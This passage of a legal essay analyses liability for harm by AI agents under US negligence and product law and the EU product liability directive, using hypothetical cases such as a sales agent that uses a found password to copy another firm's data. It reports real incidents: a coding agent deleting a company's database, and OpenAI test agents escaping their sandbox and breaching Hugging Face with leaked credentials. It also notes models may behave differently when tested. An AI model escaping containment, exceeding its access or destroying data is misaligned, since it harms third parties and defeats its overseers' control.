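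6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the data has since been restored, according to Crane and Railway. The remaining harm is about 30 hours of disruption to PocketOS and the rental businesses that depended on it. Those businesses did nothing wrong, but their loss was probably purely economic, so they might recover less in negligence than PocketOS could.

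### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two lawsuits in San Francisco now seek to hold OpenAI responsible. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed the first on September 29. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the second on November 16.

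Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the events as LASST alleges them, drawing largely on technical reports by OpenAI and the research nonprofit METR. OpenAI was measuring an unreleased model's hacking skills without the filters that normally keep its released models from high-risk cyber activity. The agents were supposed to reach the internet only through an internal copy of the software tool Artifactory. They turned that tool into a message board, used a flaw in it to reach the internet by May 26, and took administrator control of it on June 26.

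OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents quickly built another message board. On July 10 and 11 they used leaked credentials to request access to private data at Hugging Face, then uploaded a malicious dataset that made its servers disclose more credentials. Within 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrative access across several clusters of machines. About 700 agents took part.

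In a negligence claim, the July 7 restart would be the most damaging fact for OpenAI. By LASST's dates, the agents first reached the internet 45 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and OpenAI pulled the compromised tool five days before the attack. How damaging the restart is depends on what OpenAI's staff understood at the time. LASST alleges that OpenAI already knew its agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

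LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law rather than for negligence. That law lets a private party challenge a business practice that breaks another law, if the party has lost money or property. The other law here is the state's computer crime statute, which requires OpenAI to have acted "knowingly". Such knowledge requirements are a general problem in applying hacking laws to AI agents. As its own injury, LASST cites dozens of hours its staff diverted to briefing officials and the public about the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar kind of injury in 2023, in a suit by the California Medical Association. LASST wants an injunction rather than damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action.

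LASST also invokes AB 316, which is a slightly awkward fit. The law bars a defendant from arguing that AI autonomously harmed *the plaintiff*, but the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's. OpenAI could argue that the ban does not apply, or that LASST chose to spend those hours. OpenAI has called the suit "completely without merit".

California's suit has stronger support. Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated the same Unfair Competition Law, under which the state can sue without being injured itself, and that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the rights of the community. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI officials told it they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs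 in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It wants court orders, restitution and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that it also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

Bonta calls the attack foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in an environment with known weaknesses. The complaint also alleges that the models "do not behave predictably". These claims are compatible because a company that knows its models behave unpredictably can foresee that some of them will do harm, even if it cannot predict how. A court that accepted this reasoning would also help claimants against other AI companies.

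OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and notified affected organizations. Neither court case appears to have produced a ruling yet.

Neither suit appears to include a negligence claim, so a ruling on a provider's duty of care may come from another case. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, with claims that include negligence, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). On September 28, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction. But the case concerns harm linked to a chatbot that OpenAI itself offers to the public, so it would answer only part of the question about an agent that another business deploys.

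The Hugging Face cases are also easier than act D because OpenAI made most of the relevant decisions itself. It trained the model, set the tasks, left out the filters, ran the test environment and held the records. LASST writes that OpenAI "is both the developer and deployer". OpenAI therefore cannot claim that a customer misused the model or that a vendor gave the agent too much access, though it might blame the flaw in Artifactory or whoever leaked the credentials.

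In the lender's case, three companies made those decisions between them, and each can argue that the other two were at fault, as AB 316 expressly allows. The provider would presumably have sold the model with its usual safeguards on, and would have known nothing about the agent's password or browser. A finding that OpenAI was responsible for its own test would therefore do little to establish whether a provider is responsible for a customer's sales agent.

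### Proving which layer failed

A claimant in a negligence case must prove that the defendant's carelessness caused the harm, usually by showing that the harm would not have happened without it. In US civil cases, the standard of proof is "more likely than not." When several companies supplied parts of the agent, the claimant must first work out which part failed.

Logs are the best place to start. In act A, a complete log would contain the person's words as the speech software transcribed them, the model's output, any request to record a refusal, and the next day's call list. Comparing these would show where the refusal disappeared. The log may be split among the three companies, so the claimant might need a court order for each company's part.

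Logs are less useful for act D because they can show that the model generated a request to use the password, but not why. Investigators can learn more by replaying the run with one part changed. They would build a copy of the other firm's system, start the agent just before it found the password, and repeat the run many times, because a model's output varies between runs. The invented results below show how this could work.

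| What the investigators changed | Runs, out of 10,000, in which the agent used the password |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 |
| Replaced the model with a rival provider's | 35 |
| Added an instruction to use only the lender's list | 6 |
| Limited the browser to approved sites | 0 |

The extra instruction cuts the misuse by 34 runs in 40, or 85%, which suggests that the intrusion, more likely than not, would not have happened if the lender had included it. Limiting the browser eliminates the misuse, which suggests the same about the vendor's failure to limit it. Replacing the model cuts the misuse by only 12.5%, well under half, so it would be hard to prove that choosing this provider's model made the difference. A claimant might reply that both providers were careless, as the tug owners were about radios.

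The percentages do not add up to 100, since one event can have several necessary causes. Replays cannot be used to determine which company should have acted, because that depends on what reasonable care required of each.

Replays have other limits. If an agent does something once in 100,000 calls and the investigators do not know where in the call to start, they would need about 300,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Models can also sometimes distinguish a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues warn, so an agent might behave better in the copy than it did in the real system.

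The evidence may also disappear. A vendor can switch its agents to a newer model, the provider can withdraw the old one from sale, and the lender never had a copy. When the case reaches court a year later, the agent that the parties can rerun may not be the one that broke in. US courts require companies to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and can penalize those that destroy it. As soon as the firm discovers the intrusion, it should write to all three companies asking them to keep the logs, prompts, settings and exact version of the model. A provider that promised not to store business conversations may have nothing to keep except the model itself.

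Courts have sometimes helped claimants who could not identify who had harmed them. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient in California woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know who had caused it. The state's Supreme Court required the doctors and nurses involved to explain their conduct. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired toward a third, and the same court made each prove that he had not fired the shot that hit the victim's eye. The firm in act D is in much the same position as the patient, since the defendants hold all the records. But courts have applied *Ybarra* mostly to medical cases, and the rule in *Summers* applies only if every defendant was careless. EU law gives claimants more help in getting evidence.

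### Software that looks for the responsible step

Researchers are trying to automate this kind of investigation. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. They labeled each log with the agent responsible for the failure and the step where the decisive error occurred, then tested three automated methods for identifying both. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

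A court could not rely on a tool with that record. Its 53.5% accuracy is an average over many failures and gives little assurance about any particular one, even though it is just above the 50% threshold of a "more likely than not" standard. The researchers were also looking for the responsible *program* within a system. Finding it would not necessarily identify the responsible company, because a bad instruction from the deployer or a missing safeguard in the vendor's software may have caused the program's error.

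The figures date from May 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that even reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were not good enough for practical use, but today's models have long since surpassed both. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey from May, cites around ten newer papers on the problem. *ASCon* (2026) introduced another method in August, and *RecordRoute* (2026) introduced one in November for auditing agent failures. Accuracy has therefore probably improved, though it is unclear by how much on a commercial system with parts from several companies. *RecordRoute* also cites CatchBench, a benchmark about when an agent failure can be caught. That is closer to what a court needs to know in a negligence case, because a company is at fault for failing to stop something only if it had a reasonable chance to stop it.

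For now, automated tools look most useful for narrowing the search. A program could pick out the 20 most suspicious steps from thousands, and a human expert could then replay them and explain the results to a jury.

### Who would pay for act D

The lender gave the agent its sales goal and ran it with access to other firms' systems. If the lender could have switched the browser off or told the agent to use only its list, a court could well find the lender careless. Its best defense is that it is a lender, not a software company, and reasonably relied on a vendor that described the product as safe for outbound sales.

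The case against the vendor looks stronger, at least if it supplied the open browser by default. The vendor builds agents for a living, should have known about the incidents earlier in 2026, and could have added a restriction once for all its customers. If it had shipped the agent with the browser off and a clear warning, and the lender had turned the browser on, most of the blame would move to the lender.

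The model provider is likely to avoid liability unless the firm can show a specific failure, such as a decision not to tell customers about an internal test in which the model often used credentials it had found. If the provider had published that result and warned vendors to restrict access, it would have a fairly strong defense.

The firm's own conduct also matters, because a court would reduce its award if it had left the password on a public web page. If the agent instead found the password in an old file on the lender's system, the lender looks more at fault.

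Suppose the firm proves a $1 million loss and persuades the court that negligence law covers it. The jury assigns 55% of the fault to the vendor, 35% to the lender, 10% to the firm and none to the provider. The firm can recover at most $900,000. In California, where defendants are jointly liable for economic losses of this kind, it could collect all $900,000 from the lender, which would then have to seek $550,000 from the vendor. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the lender would owe $350,000. If the vendor had gone bankrupt, the firm might not recover the other $550,000.

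The fault percentages would be largely a matter of judgment, because no appellate court appears to have divided blame for an AI agent's conduct in this way. They would also depend on evidence the defendants control. If the logs were missing and the model had been withdrawn, the firm could probably still show that its data left through the lender's agent, but it might not be able to show whose carelessness let that happen. Under ordinary negligence rules, it would then recover nothing.

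## US product liability for the model and the agent built on it

A claimant who can't prove whose carelessness caused the harm may do better by arguing that the agent was a defective product. O'Neill and Damsky argue in *Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products* (2025) that this shifts attention from the company's conduct to the product's design, which helps when outsiders can't see how an AI system reached a decision. The claimant also doesn't need a contract with the seller.

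Strict product liability applies to companies that make or sell products, so it fits the platform vendor and perhaps the model provider. It mostly leaves out the lender, which bought and used the agent but did not sell it. A company that sells only to businesses can still be liable. In *West v. Caterpillar Tractor*, a 1976 case about a road grader, the Florida Supreme Court extended strict liability to injured bystanders, and the firm that lost its data in act D is also a bystander.

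### Three kinds of defect and two tests

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, like a bottle with a hairline crack. It has a design defect if the maker built it as planned but the plan was unreasonably dangerous. It has a warning defect if the seller did not give adequate warnings or instructions.

Manufacturing defect claims are the easiest for claimants because they don't require proposing a better design. They rarely fit a language model, because everyone using a given version gets the same trained parameters, though a claim could fit if a vendor loaded a corrupted file. A claimant could argue that each bad output is a faulty item, since the provider never wanted it. Courts would probably resist this, because the same design generated the good outputs and accepting the argument would make the provider liable for every error, however rare.

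Courts judge design defects by one of two tests or a mixture of them. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or foreseeable use. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, who blame ChatGPT for their son's death, rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test works best for things people understand from daily life. Most people expect a telephone salesperson to stop when told to, which would help a claim over act A, but they have no settled expectations about what software will do with a password it finds. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's highest court confined the test to designs that jurors can judge from everyday experience, so it probably would not cover act D in that state.

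Under the risk-utility test, as O'Neill and Damsky describe it, a design is defective if a reasonable manufacturer could have made it safer without undermining its usefulness or making it prohibitively expensive. New York courts also consider how aware the user was of the danger and whether the maker could spread the cost of an improvement. The test resembles Judge Hand's formula for negligence, so strict liability for design is closer to negligence than its name suggests.

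Two differences still favour the claimant. A vendor is liable for a defective part it bought from someone else, even if it could not have discovered the flaw. And in California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury. This helps a lot when the claimant has no way to inspect the model.

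### What a safer design would look like

Many courts expect the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. For a car, that might be a stronger door latch. A language model has no equivalent part to swap, because training adjusts billions of numbers together and a change that suppresses one behaviour can alter others. The claimant could propose different training, a filter on the model's output, or tighter limits on what the agent can do with it. For the lender's agent, most of the promising changes are outside the model.

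| Act | A safer design | Who could build it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, missed refusals | Treat any apparent refusal as a refusal | Vendor | Loses some willing customers |
| B, invented rate | Read rates from an approved table | Vendor | Less flexible conversation |
| C, calls to strangers | Dial only numbers on the uploaded list | Vendor | Almost none |
| D, stolen data | Limit the browser to approved sites | Vendor | Some blocked research |
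| D, stolen data | Train the model to ignore passwords nobody gave it | Model provider | Fewer legitimate logins succeed |

In the invented replays of act D, a rival's model misused the password almost as often as the original did, so the rival's model is weak evidence of a safer design. Limiting the browser stopped the misuse, so that change is much stronger evidence.

Suppose the provider could retrain its model so that misuse fell from 40 to 10 in every 10,000 runs, but the retrained model also abandoned 300 in every 10,000 logins that its user had authorized. It might be a worse product for programmers who rely on those logins, and a court would have to weigh their loss against the benefit to outsiders. A setting that let each vendor choose the cautious behaviour would avoid most of that trade-off. If the provider could have offered one cheaply, the plaintiff would have a stronger argument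 for that setting than for a different model.

The claimant must also link the design to the harm. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a bystander killed by a car on Autopilot, a federal court in Florida required evidence under either test that the design was a substantial factor in the harm. The court found that the expert evidence was strong enough to deny Tesla's request to decide the design claim without a trial. To show this link for an AI agent, experts would need something like the replays.

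### Whether unpredictable output is a defect

A provider can argue that unpredictability is not a defect because everyone knows that language models vary their answers and sometimes get things wrong. Under the commentary to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, good whiskey is not defective merely because it makes people drunk, but whiskey contaminated with a dangerous amount of fusel oil is. The provider would compare a model's unpredictability to good whiskey's ability to make people drunk.

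That argument is convincing for variation itself, since customers pay for an agent that can phrase an offer in many ways. It is much less convincing when the variation leads to harmful or illegal acts, which customers are not paying for.

According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, courts and scholars disagree about whether to define defects by average performance, inherent risk or user control. The choice would affect act A. If human telemarketers miss 3% of refusals and the agent misses 2%, the agent does better on average. But it could still be defective if a simple change to its filter would have caught nearly all the refusals it missed, just as a car that is safer than most can still have a defective brake.

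The model is known to be unpredictable, so the vendor probably has to design around that. A vendor that knows the model sometimes breaks instructions, yet lets it dial any number or open any website, has chosen a risky design. The same argument applies, less strongly, to a provider whose model breaks instructions far more often than comparable models do.

The UIC Law Library also notes that AI systems can change after release, which makes it harder to speak of a fixed design. Courts traditionally judge a product as it was when it left the maker's control. A model that customers reach through an API (a software interface) stays on the provider's computers and never leaves its control in that sense, so the claimant has to establish which version was running at the time of the incident. But the provider can also correct the model for every customer at once, which makes a long delay after discovering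 a problem harder to defend.

### Whether a model is a product at all

Product liability applies only if the model or agent is a "product". The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* defines a product as tangible personal property sold commercially for use or consumption, and includes other things, such as electricity, whose distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. It excludes services, and a model provider can argue that it sells a service because customers pay for each use and receive only text.

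Courts have also long refused to treat ideas and words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms needed liver transplants after eating them. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to yield its intended result might be a product.

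The main argument for treating software as a product is based on what the software does. In *Doe v. Lyft* (2024), a driver with a fraudulent account had allegedly assaulted a passenger. A federal court in Kansas said the app could be a product because it performed its own job of matching riders and drivers. O'Neill and Damsky list six states in which courts have treated some software as a product, including California, Texas and Florida. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe a wider shift from viewing software as a service to viewing it as a product.

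The Third Circuit took a different view in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), which concerned a risk-scoring tool that New Jersey judges used when deciding whom to release before trial. It held that the tool was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it provided information and recommendations and partly because nobody had distributed it commercially. The decision is not binding precedent, but it is a reminder that most of the favourable rulings involve consumer apps.

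Under these authorities, the lender's agent looks more like a product when it performs functions, such as dialling strangers or opening another firm's system, than when it talks. Act B is only words, so a defendant would compare the invented rate to bad advice in a book. The claimant could reply that the defect was the missing link to the lender's rate table. Whether that reply succeeds depends on how readily courts separate design from content.

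### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In the leading case on that separation, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which made the chatbot app Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after months of intense conversations with the app's characters.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* to proceed. She treated the company's app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained about what the app's characters said and about its design: the app did not confirm users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that the harmful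 conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

That last step favors claimants, since a skilled lawyer can present most complaints about words as complaints about design. Almost any harmful output is possible only because the designer failed to prevent it. Conway also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

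In that ruling, the court decided only whether the claims were legally plausible if Garcia's allegations were true. In July 2025 it refused to certify an immediate appeal, according to the National Law Review. *The Warning Label*, by scenarica, reports that the case then settled in a package covering four states. No appeals court reviewed the reasoning, and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

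The argument has since moved to bigger companies. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In one of them, *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs blame the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT for a 23-year-old's mental illness and suicide, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Coordination puts similar cases before one judge but does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. An April 2026 ruling in *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a federal case that includes strict liability claims over design and warnings, did not decide that either. The judge ruled only that overlapping state litigation was not a reason to halt the case, Courthouse News reports.

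The defendants want courts to reject or narrow *Garcia*. In May 2026 Google moved to dismiss a suit over the suicide of a man who used its Gemini chatbot, arguing that the claims are really about the chatbot's output (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026). OpenAI has gone further in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

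Rulings on social media offer some guidance, though they differ. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) presents *Garcia* as an extension of the federal social media cases, where the court looked at the function of each feature. In the parallel California litigation, the state court rejected strict product liability claims in 2023 but let negligence claims continue. A jury there later found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child, and the judge refused to overturn the verdict on June 9, 2026, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. A claimant whose strict product liability claim fails can therefore still win on negligent design. The firm warns, however, that courts may treat language models differently and that the law will stay unsettled until appeals courts rule.

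All these AI cases concern chatbots that companies offered directly to the public, and most involve a death. The companies designed the whole experience, so nobody had to separate the model from the product built on it. A provider that sells a model to the lender's vendor is in a different position. (The EU has removed some of this doubt by expressly counting software as a product in its new directive, and the proposed AI LEAD Act would do the same for AI systems in the US.)

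### The Section 230 defence

Section 230 covers other people's content, so it is a poor fit for a model's own output. When a radio host named Walters sued OpenAI over a false statement by ChatGPT, the company won under ordinary defamation law without invoking Section 230. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that OpenAI had no reason to risk a bad precedent when it could win without that defense.

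The rulings so far depend on how the defendant used AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a federal court in California held in *Ryan v. X* that a platform keeps its protection when it uses AI to moderate other people's posts. The same court has been less protective when a platform's AI helps write advertisements. According to Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, its 2026 decision in *Bouck v. Meta* could make a platform a creator of false advertising just because it supplied the tool that generated the ad. That precedent would be alarming for a calling platform, although the court was assuming the allegations were true.

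According to Quinn Emanuel, courts have often let claims that challenge an AI system's design proceed without discussing Section 230. Defendants that raise Section 230 and lose may have to wait to appeal. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's attempt to appeal such rulings immediately in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (opinion by Nguyen, 2026).

### When the maker of a part is liable

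If the agent is a product, the vendor made the finished product and the model provider supplied a component. The vendor is in the position of the carmaker in *MacPherson*, which sold a car with a defective wheel made by another company. The component-supplier rule decides when the model provider is liable too.

The Florida court in *Garcia* took its rule for component makers from the Restatement. A component maker is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the design of the finished product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. Otherwise, it is not liable for what someone else builds with the part, because a company that sells valves to hundreds of factories cannot check the design of every machine that contains one.

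Google denied making the Character.AI app "or any component part of it", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). Garcia alleged that the model underlying the app began at Google, that Google contributed technology to its design, and that Google's cloud service and specialized chips were necessary to build and run it. Conway found these allegations enough for the claim to proceed. The claim would have failed if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public.

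The weight the court gave to computing power is questionable. Nearly every AI company rents chips, and supplying them does not usually make a company a co-designer of what its customer builds. Conway contrasted the case with *Bearint v. Johnson Controls*, in which a supplier that had designed car seats with the carmaker had not substantially participated in integrating them. That seems hard to reconcile with liability for a cloud supplier. Google's closer ties to Character.AI may explain the difference. Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Character.AI grew out of Google, which later licensed its technology and rehired key engineers.

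In an ordinary API sale, the provider has little involvement in integrating the model into the agent. Suppose it offers the vendor the same model, price and documentation as everyone else, and the vendor writes the calling software, supplies the browser and decides what counts as a refusal. Answering each request from its servers does not by itself make the provider a participant in the integration, so the claimant must show that the model was defective on its own. The model might be defective if it failed much more often than rival models to follow clear instructions not to use passwords it found. It probably would not be if it performed about as well as the alternatives, even in an agent with an unrestricted browser.

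Suppose the provider's engineers spend two months with the vendor tuning the model on sales calls. They reward the model for completed loan applications, choose which tools it can use and approve the finished agent. This is much more involvement than designing a seat to fit a car. If the tuning made the agent treat "no" as an objection to overcome, the provider helped create the defect behind act A. It would still not be liable for everything the agent did, because the integration must have caused the defect. For example, improving the agent's pronunciation of street names would not make the provider liable for the stolen data in act D.

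When the vendor tunes the model with the provider's standard tool, the case falls awkwardly in the middle. The provider's computers run the training, but the vendor chooses the examples and the goal. This looks more like a customer cutting a part to size than like joint design, unless the provider reviewed the examples or advised on the rewards.

Garcia also persuaded the court to let her pursue a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. The judge relied on the allegation that Google had tailored its services to this customer, unlike a platform open to everyone on the same terms. Standard terms therefore help an API provider in two separate arguments.

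### Warnings to a buyer that knows the technology

A provider may also be liable for failing to warn, even if the model's design was sound. But the lack of a warning must have caused the harm. The court in *Garcia* explained that a claim fails under Florida law if the claimant did not read the warnings or already knew the danger. Garcia's claim survived because she alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers.

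When a supplier sells a part to an expert business, the question is usually whether it can rely on that business to warn others. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about a company that had supplied asbestos to the manufacturer Johns-Manville, the California Supreme Court held that it sometimes can. A supplier can satisfy its duty to warn by selling to a buyer that knows or should know of the danger, if the supplier actually and reasonably relies on that buyer to warn people further down the supply chain. The supplier still lost because it had not conclusively shown such reliance.

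A platform vendor is a sophisticated buyer about general facts, so the model provider does not need to warn it that language models make mistakes. The provider may well need to warn it if, for example, the newest version is five times as likely as the old one to use passwords it was not given, because only the provider has those test results. A line in the terms of service saying that the output "may be inaccurate" would not convey that.

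The vendor and the lender will find it harder to rely on warnings for acts A, C and D because of who is affected. The vendor can warn the lender, but neither company can usefully warn a stranger before the agent phones, or a firm before the agent breaks in. In these cases, a warning is useful only if it leads the vendor or the lender to restrict the agent. A warning also does not generally excuse a bad design if a reasonable company would have removed the danger. For example, a vendor does more by locking a dialler to the customer's list than by shipping it unrestricted with a caution in the manual.

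### Losses that product liability does not cover

Most claims over the lender's agent would fail for the simpler reason that nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. The economic-loss rule limits product claims for purely financial loss, as it does negligence claims. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), turbines on several oil tankers had malfunctioned and damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court reasoned that when a product fails to deliver what the buyer paid for, the claim belongs in contract law, because the parties can set a price for that risk in their contract.

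The rule bars product liability claims over most of the four acts. The people in acts A and C were annoyed and lost a little time, so they have to rely on the TCPA's fixed damages. The borrower in act B would do better to sue the lender for negligent misrepresentation. Courts are willing to apply such older torts to AI output. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a defamation claim over false statements by Google's Bard chatbot, according to Claims Journal (2026).

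Act D is a closer case because, again, it is doubtful whether copied data counts as damaged property. The usual justification for the rule is weak here because the firm had no contract in which to bargain over the risk. But O'Neill and Damsky report that claimants typically need physical injury or property damage whether or not they have a contract with the maker. The firm would have a much better claim if the agent had disabled a machine.

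The same rule applies if the lender sues the vendor over fines, refunds and lost customers. These losses arise because a product it bought did not perform as expected, so it would have to claim under its contract.

Other outbound agents could easily cause harm that falls outside the rule. A clinic's reminder agent might tell a patient to take twice the prescribed dose, or a maintenance company's agent might switch off a tenant's refrigeration and spoil a warehouse of food. A patient injured by the overdose could argue that the vendor should have made the agent read doses only from the medical record. The vendor could be strictly liable for that design if a court treats the agent as a product. The model provider could again rely on the component-supplier rule, unless the model was unusually prone to inventing doses or the provider had helped tune it for the clinic.

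## European liability rules for AI products

US courts still disagree about whether an AI model is a product, but EU legislation now counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if nobody was careless. The directive, numbered 2024/2853, covers products that come onto the market after December 8, 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. The original text gave the date as December 9, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it.

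Suppose the lender uses its calling agent in Europe, and the vendor launched that agent in October 2026. The old rules apply at first. But a substantially modified product counts as a new one, and a software update can be a substantial modification. If the vendor adds a web browser to the agent in 2027, the new directive may then apply to the agent.

### Which harms count

Only human beings can claim, and only for some kinds of harm. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything the owner uses only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law, purely financial loss and invasions of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. The directive therefore covers none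 of the lender's four unwanted acts.

| What the agent does | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acts A and C, unwanted calls | Usually not | Annoyance and loss of privacy do not count |
| Act B, the invented rate | No | The borrower loses only money |
| Act D, the stolen contact data | No | The victim is a company, and the agent copied the data without destroying it |
| Deletes a borrower's family photos | Yes | The borrower loses private data |
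| Tells a patient to take a double dose | Perhaps | The patient is injured, but by information |

A borrower might give the agent access to an online storage account to fetch a payslip, and the agent might delete a folder of family photos to make room for a copy. If a specialist charges €900 to restore them, the borrower can claim that amount. If the borrower has a free backup, there is probably no financial loss to claim. Compensation for distress depends on national law. The borrower could not claim for photos also used in a business, because the directive excludes data with any professional use. It does cover physical property used for both work and home, such as a laptop.

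The double dose is a harder case because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A vendor would compare its agent's advice to the newspaper's. The patient could answer that the agent is software, which the directive covers, and that a fault in how the software ran caused the wrong dose. The patient's argument seems better, but no court appears to have decided the point.

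People whom the directive leaves out may have other claims. EU privacy law generally requires consent for automated marketing calls, but unlike the TCPA, it sets no fixed damages per call. People whose details the agent took in act D may have a claim under data protection law. The borrower in act B would rely on national law. A court might treat the promise as the lender's own statement, much as the Munich court treated Google's summaries as Google's own.

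### Who counts as a manufacturer

The platform vendor is the manufacturer of the agent. It is liable for defects in its own software and in any component it built in, including the model. The model provider is a component manufacturer, and the borrower can sue it too if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The provider is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the vendor's design or instructions. The US component-supplier doctrine has a similar limit.

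In the photo case, the provider would ask why the vendor's software let the model delete files when the job only required reading them. The provider's defense is much weaker if the vendor had a good reason to allow deletion and the model deleted the photos despite a clear instruction to leave existing files alone.

If the vendor built the agent on a free, open-source model released outside any commercial activity, the borrower could sue only the vendor, even if the flaw was in the model. Many model providers are based outside the EU, so the directive also lets claimants sue the product's importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU.

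The lender appears not to be liable as a manufacturer because it only uses the agent. It would count as a manufacturer if it built its own agent directly on a provider's model, since that status covers companies that develop products for their own use. Branding can also make a company liable as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) warns that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, though not for lost money. The lender does not sell its agent, but the agent introduces itself with the lender's name. It is unclear whether this presents the lender as the manufacturer, since a listener might just as easily take the name to mean that the call is about the lender's loans.

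The lender can also become a manufacturer by changing the agent. If product safety law has no threshold of its own for the product, a modification is substantial when it meets both of these conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

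Writing a new sales script would not meet the first condition, because the vendor expects its customers to write scripts. Connecting a sales agent to borrowers' private storage, with permission to delete, could meet both conditions. The lender would then be liable as a manufacturer if it made the change outside the vendor's control. The connection counts as within the vendor's control if the vendor supplied or approved it, but not if the vendor merely left it technically possible. The lender can still avoid liability by proving that the damage came from a part of the agent that its change did not affect.

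### When unexpected behavior is a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to propose a better design, although many US courts expect one. The court considers the product's foreseeable use, other products likely to be connected to it, and any ability to keep learning. A warning does not stop an unsafe product from being defective, so writing "may delete files" in the manual would not help the vendor.

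Under one recital, a manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable if the behavior causes harm. Claimants will argue that any unexpected behavior that causes harm is therefore enough for liability. Manufacturers can reply that the articles still require a defect, and that recitals help courts interpret the articles but cannot add to them. They can also point out that the recital is about products that learn after sale, whereas a language model's parameters usually stay the same until the provider releases a new version.

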